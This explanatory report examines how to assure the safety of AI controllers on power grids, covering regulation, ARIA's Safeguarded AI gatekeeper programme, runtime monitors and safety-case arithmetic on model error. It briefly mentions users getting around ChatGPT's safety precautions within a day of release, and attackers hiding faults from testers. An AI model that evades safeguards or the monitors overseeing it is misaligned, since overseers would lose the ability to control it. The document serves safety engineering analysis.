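The new framework is stricter than Regulation 157 about systems that keep learning in service. Bennett Jones notes that under the framework, automated driving may not rely on systems that modify themselves in real time, whereas Regulation 157 only requires manufacturers to document how such algorithms process data. The stricter rule helps support any numerical guarantee, since a proof or test record covers one fixed controller.

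### Electricity has frameworks but no number for AI

EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to help utilities assess AI before they use it in critical grid applications. According to T&D World, EPRI plans a risk framework that describes failure modes, guardrails and degrees of autonomy, and sorts uses of AI into tiers. It also plans templates for suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source toolkit for assessing the system. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including large utilities, grid operators, Microsoft and Nvidia.

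SAFERai.power is a voluntary process and so far sets no minimum performance. It could still be useful for rare conditions if its templates require suppliers to state the range of conditions their evidence covers. A supplier of the battery network would then have to disclose that its training data had almost no hours above 125 MW, so the utility would know about the gap without further testing.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is also a founding member. Its president, Jim Robb, said that understanding the benefits and risks of AI will be critical as utilities adopt it more widely. His statement includes no numerical or process requirement. NERC's existing standards still apply to the grid as a whole, whatever software its operators use.

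In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to act sooner on AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that few guardrails exist and that the time to add them is limited. They cite the internet as a precedent, since utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They recommend making infrastructure more resilient through measures based on established practice for adopting new technology, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They also expect AI to leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time, which would weaken any safety plan that depends on an operator taking over. The paper's proposals have no legal force.

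In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz argues that the goal should be a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. Zonouz helped plan a National Academies workshop on AI in the electricity system, scheduled for 26 October 2026.

Grid planners could turn this into a numerical requirement by adding the failure of an AI controller to the events that the N-1 rule covers. They would have to decide what kind of failure to include and how many controllers can fail together. At a demand of 140 MW, the line is 40 MW over its limit if the battery's controller stops, and 80 MW over if the controller charges the battery at 40 MW. If 100 towns use the same network and all their batteries stop at the height of the peak, the grid loses 4,000 MW at once. Operators in continental Europe size their fastest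 reserves for a sudden loss of only 3,000 MW.

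## Should safety be claimed as a number?

Regulators mostly tell developers how to work and set no maximum failure rate for the learned controller. Some AI researchers want to require a quantitative guarantee before anyone deploys an AI system that could do serious harm. Critics doubt that the number would mean much, because it can be no more reliable than the model of the world it is based on.

### The case for quantitative guarantees

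*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) builds such a guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. For the battery network, the world model would contain the range of demand, the line's 100 MW limit and the rate at which the battery empties. The specification would limit the overload, and an ordinary network verifier could check each decision.

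The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every input. A reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification also counts as a guarantee. If neither is available, an acceptable fallback is an estimate of that limit, which approaches the right value as computing time grows. This is much weaker because the estimate may still be too low when engineers stop the computation.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For example, engineers who don't know how much severe cold weakens the battery could have the model allow any output from 80 to 100 percent of the network's command. The proved floor then drops from −2.5 to −10 MW, but it holds in the cold weather where the original floor failed.

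Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such a guarantee. Testers may miss a serious fault, and an attacker can hide one so well that finding it is as hard as breaking a code. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. That example is less relevant to a battery, since the weather isn't trying to defeat the controller. A stronger argument for infrastructure is that test results apply only while conditions resemble those of the test. If an automated car drives a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars. (Even without that change, the confidence level is only 63 percent.)

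They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but it doesn't show that certifying each bridge with a number reduced the failures. Their other reason for wanting numbers is political, since a society can then decide how many accidents of a given size it will accept per year and hold developers to that limit.

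### ARIA's programme and its grid project

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original aim of "constructing guaranteed safety". The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed that frontier AI and human experts together build a "gatekeeper" that monitors other AI systems and keeps their behaviour safe. ARIA hoped an operator would be using the result in a critical physical system by 2028. It set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects and listed balancing supply and demand on a power grid in real time as one possible use.

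One of the pilots, SAGEflex, ran from February 2025 to May 2026 at Oxford. It dealt with the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that will join Britain's grid over the next decade, too many for one central computer to direct. Thomas Morstyn, the project's leader, calls the lack of rigorous safeguarding "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* lists the project's objectives: to develop test problems, build a software platform for training and comparing learned controllers, and extend the platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

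The project's main published result is a training method. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulated 1,000 homes, each with a battery, a heat pump or a generator, on a standard test grid. A separate small neural network controls each device using only local measurements and doesn't communicate with the others. During training, a full model of the grid's power flows calculates how each action affects voltages throughout it, and a penalty discourages violations of the grid's limits. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

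On one test day, networks trained without the penalty let the voltage rise 0.0362 per unit above its upper limit of 1.05. With the penalty, the largest violation was 0.0095, about a quarter as much, and the day's operating cost rose by 6 percent. Over 31 days not used in training, the controllers' operating costs were about 12 percent lower than those of a simple baseline in which batteries stayed idle, heat pumps held a fixed temperature and generators ran at full power.

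These improvements are useful, but they are test results from a single January. A penalty makes violations smaller but doesn't prove a limit on them, and the voltage still went outside its permitted band. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists one other key output, on using AI data centres to help stabilise grid frequency, and describes neither as having a safety guarantee. That is a fair result for a pilot, because ARIA asked the pilot teams to write models and specifications by hand and planned to supply the tools for producing guarantees in a later phase.

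### Why ARIA changed direction

That later phase did not go ahead as planned. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency was dropping its plan to fund specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple said that each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The agency decided to expand its mathematical toolkit instead.

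ARIA later made cybersecurity the main application and cancelled the second call for projects on physical systems, but let the existing pilots finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure.

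*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It moves the £18 million for machine learning to the toolkit and postpones work on energy and other physical systems until the tools mature. One design it envisages for those systems combines a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, all certified as a whole. This combination is known as the Simplex architecture.

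ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so they are not evidence about whether engineers can guarantee a grid controller's performance. But the change means that ARIA's planned demonstration for physical systems, which would have provided some evidence on that question, is no longer on its original schedule.

### What a proof leaves untouched

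Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) object that the physical model and the specification are the weakest parts of a guarantee, and that proof does not correct them. If the model wrongly assumes that the battery delivers its full output in severe cold, a better verifier will not make the resulting guarantee true.

The specification can be wrong even if the model is right. Suppose the engineers limit the line's average load in each hour to 100 MW. A controller could meet this limit by sending 120 MW down the line for half an hour and 80 MW for the other half, which might overheat the conductor. The controller would still pass verification because its hourly average is within the limit.

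Supporters of guarantees largely accept this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and therefore wants better tools for people to inspect them. Supporters and critics disagree about how much a guarantee is worth while the specifications and assumptions remain uncertain.

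### One in a billion with a 1 percent doubt

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to calculate this. They were writing about catastrophic risks such as those some people feared from particle accelerators, but the calculation applies to any very low probability. If $F$ is the failure and $A$ means that the argument for safety is sound, then

$$P(F)=P(F\mid A)\,P(A)+P(F\mid\neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

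A safety proof provides only $P(F\mid A)$, the probability of failure if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model behind the proof is wrong. If nothing is known about how the controller would perform in that case, engineers have to allow for certain failure, and the bound is

$$10^{-9}\times0.99+1\times0.01\approx 1\%$$

The proof therefore establishes a bound of 1 in 100, ten million times weaker than the headline figure. Lowering the proved rate to 1 in a trillion would make no practical difference. The table shows how the bound improves if the engineers have other reasons to think a wrong model would not be disastrous.

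| Failure probability if the model is wrong | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| Unknown, so assumed certain | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |

In an example from Ord and colleagues, the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

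Doubt about an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but when the reported probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Correcting for this doubt matters little for modest claims. If engineers claim a failure probability of 1 in 100, and the probability would be 1 in 10 if their model were wrong, a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong raises the total only from 1 to 1.09 percent.

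Past errors can help judge whether a doubt of 1 percent is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. They also describe a search routine in the standard Java library whose fault went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Medicine and software are only rough guides to a grid model. The verified racing cars, which failed in 36 of 100 runs in an ordinary hallway, are a closer comparison, although the hallway's shiny walls made the test particularly severe.

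An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that each of these is good enough, then

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

A formal proof with a trustworthy checker brings $P(C)$ close to one but does not change the other two factors, which is the critics' point.

Very small numbers can also mislead people about how much is known. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a speaker at Oxford mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$, and cites the physicist Lisa Randall's view that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much larger. "Meaningless" seems too strong for an engineering proof, because a proved limit rules out one cause of failure even when it provides little information about the total risk.

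### Replies to the argument from model error

A partial guarantee is useful because engineers can see from it where the remaining risks are. For example, the floor of −2.5 MW is proved for a charged battery and a line with its full capacity. An operator who sees a 20 MW overload at 130 MW knows that one of the assumptions has failed, and can look for an empty battery or a faulty meter. Ammann also proposes monitoring whether new observations fit the mathematical model.

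The best evidence for partial guarantees comes from software. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But software is much easier to model than a grid in an ice storm, because engineers wrote every line of it.

Supporters can also compare the learned controller with what operators use now, since both operate under the same uncertainty. For example, the simulator discussed earlier omits the battery's one-fifth loss of output in severe cold. At a demand of 140 MW, the simulated and real margins are as follows.

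| | Margin in the simulator (MW) | Real margin (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery network | −2.5 | −10 |
| Hand-written backup rule | 0 | −8 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 2 |

Each controller's real margin is at least 7.5 MW worse than its simulated margin, but the difference between the two controllers changes by only 0.5 MW. The simulator is therefore a much better guide to which controller to choose than to how either will perform. The comparison becomes unreliable if the simulator's error affects only one controller, for example if only the network depends on a weather forecast that fails in storms. The operator also can't use the comparison to decide how much load to be ready to disconnect.

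ARIA's original call required each application to have an existing predictor or controller for comparison. GradMAP's simple baseline, which left every battery idle, was weak because no operator would choose to do that. Shared test problems should help. For example, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the French grid operator RTE, provides a benchmark for groups of learned grid controllers.

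Another reply is to restrict guarantees to narrow systems whose physics is well known. ARIA wanted problems that were "known in principle" and not highly sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. It wanted the difficulty to come from the number of parts rather than from unsolved science. Power grids meet much of this description, because engineers have used the power flow equations for decades.

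This is probably the best of the replies, but it supports the equations better than the rest of the model. Known physics can explain the Iberian blackout, but nobody had planned for the combination of events that caused it. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the probability that the theory used for a grid is sound, $P(T)$, can be very close to one while the probability that the model is right given that theory, $P(M\mid T)$, is much lower.

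### Safety cases and components without faults

Dependability researchers such as Littlewood, John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield take a middle position. They are willing to use numbers, but want the doubts about them stated openly in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, and cite Bloomfield's work in support.

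Suppose the operator in the battery example has bought a larger battery that can last through the whole peak. A simple safety case for the −2.5 MW floor might contain the following claims, each with an assessor's judgement of how likely it is to be false.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's instructions keep the margin at or above −2.5 MW | Mathematical proof | A fault in the verifier | 0.1% |
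| The battery is full when the peak begins | Operating records | A long cold spell beforehand | 2% |
| The battery delivers what the network instructs | Manufacturer's tests | Few tests in severe cold | 4% |
| The line can carry 100 MW | Design data and inspections | Loss of the parallel line | 1% |

The floor may fail if any of the claims is false, so the total doubt is at most the sum, 7.1 percent. This holds even if a single storm would make several claims false at once. A perfect verifier would reduce the total only to 7 percent, whereas testing the battery in a cold chamber could remove more than half of the doubt. The percentages are judgements and could be badly wrong, but writing them down lets a regulator challenge each one.

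The same researchers also make use of confidence that a simple component has no faults at all. Engineers can justify it much more easily for a one-line backup rule than for a neural network. Suppose that the network fails in 1 of every 100,000 hours, and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the backup, including its monitor and switch, is free of faults. Then

$$P(\text{both fail})\ \le\ P(\text{network fails})\times P(\text{backup has a fault})=10^{-5}\times0.01=10^{-7}$$

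This calculation does not require the two controllers' failures to be independent, unlike the multiplication of two failure rates that Butler and Finelli rejected. Whether the backup has a fault does not depend on conditions such as a cold evening. Even if it has one, both controllers cannot fail together more often than the network fails. The 1 percent doubt is therefore multiplied by the network's failure rate, whereas in Ord and colleagues' worst case the doubt alone sets the bound.

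The improvement applies only to doubts about the backup. If the parallel line fails, both controllers will overload the remaining line, and the network's failure rate will no longer be 1 in 100,000. Engineers still have to add the full doubt about the plant model to the total, unless they know something about how the controllers would perform if the model were wrong.

### Where the two sides part

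Both sides agree that testing alone cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion. They differ mainly over how often a careful model of a narrow system will be wrong in ways that matter. The verified software that withstood attack supports the optimists, and the racing cars and the Iberian blackout support the critics. All three cases fit the view that a model is more likely to be wrong the more of the uncontrolled physical world it has to describe.

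They also differ over whether to publish a number that depends on so many assumptions. A number makes it possible to compare designs and enforce a limit, but readers may easily mistake a conditional probability for an unconditional one. The nuclear industry's suggested cap on claims for a single software-based system is a compromise that keeps the number but limits how optimistic it can be.

Experience can reduce doubt about the model. Suppose again that the proved rate is one in a billion per hour and the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Ten years of independent hours without a failure would almost certainly rule out a model error that causes frequent failures. The conservative Bayesian method assumes the least favourable failure rate that remains, and its bound improves from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 23 million per hour. For ordinary conditions, this is a strong reply to the critics.

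A cold peak that comes once a decade provides only one trial in the same ten years. If the controller gets through it, the bound on the probability of failure at the next peak falls only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400. The argument from model error is therefore strongest in rare and extreme conditions, where operators have the least experience to counter it.
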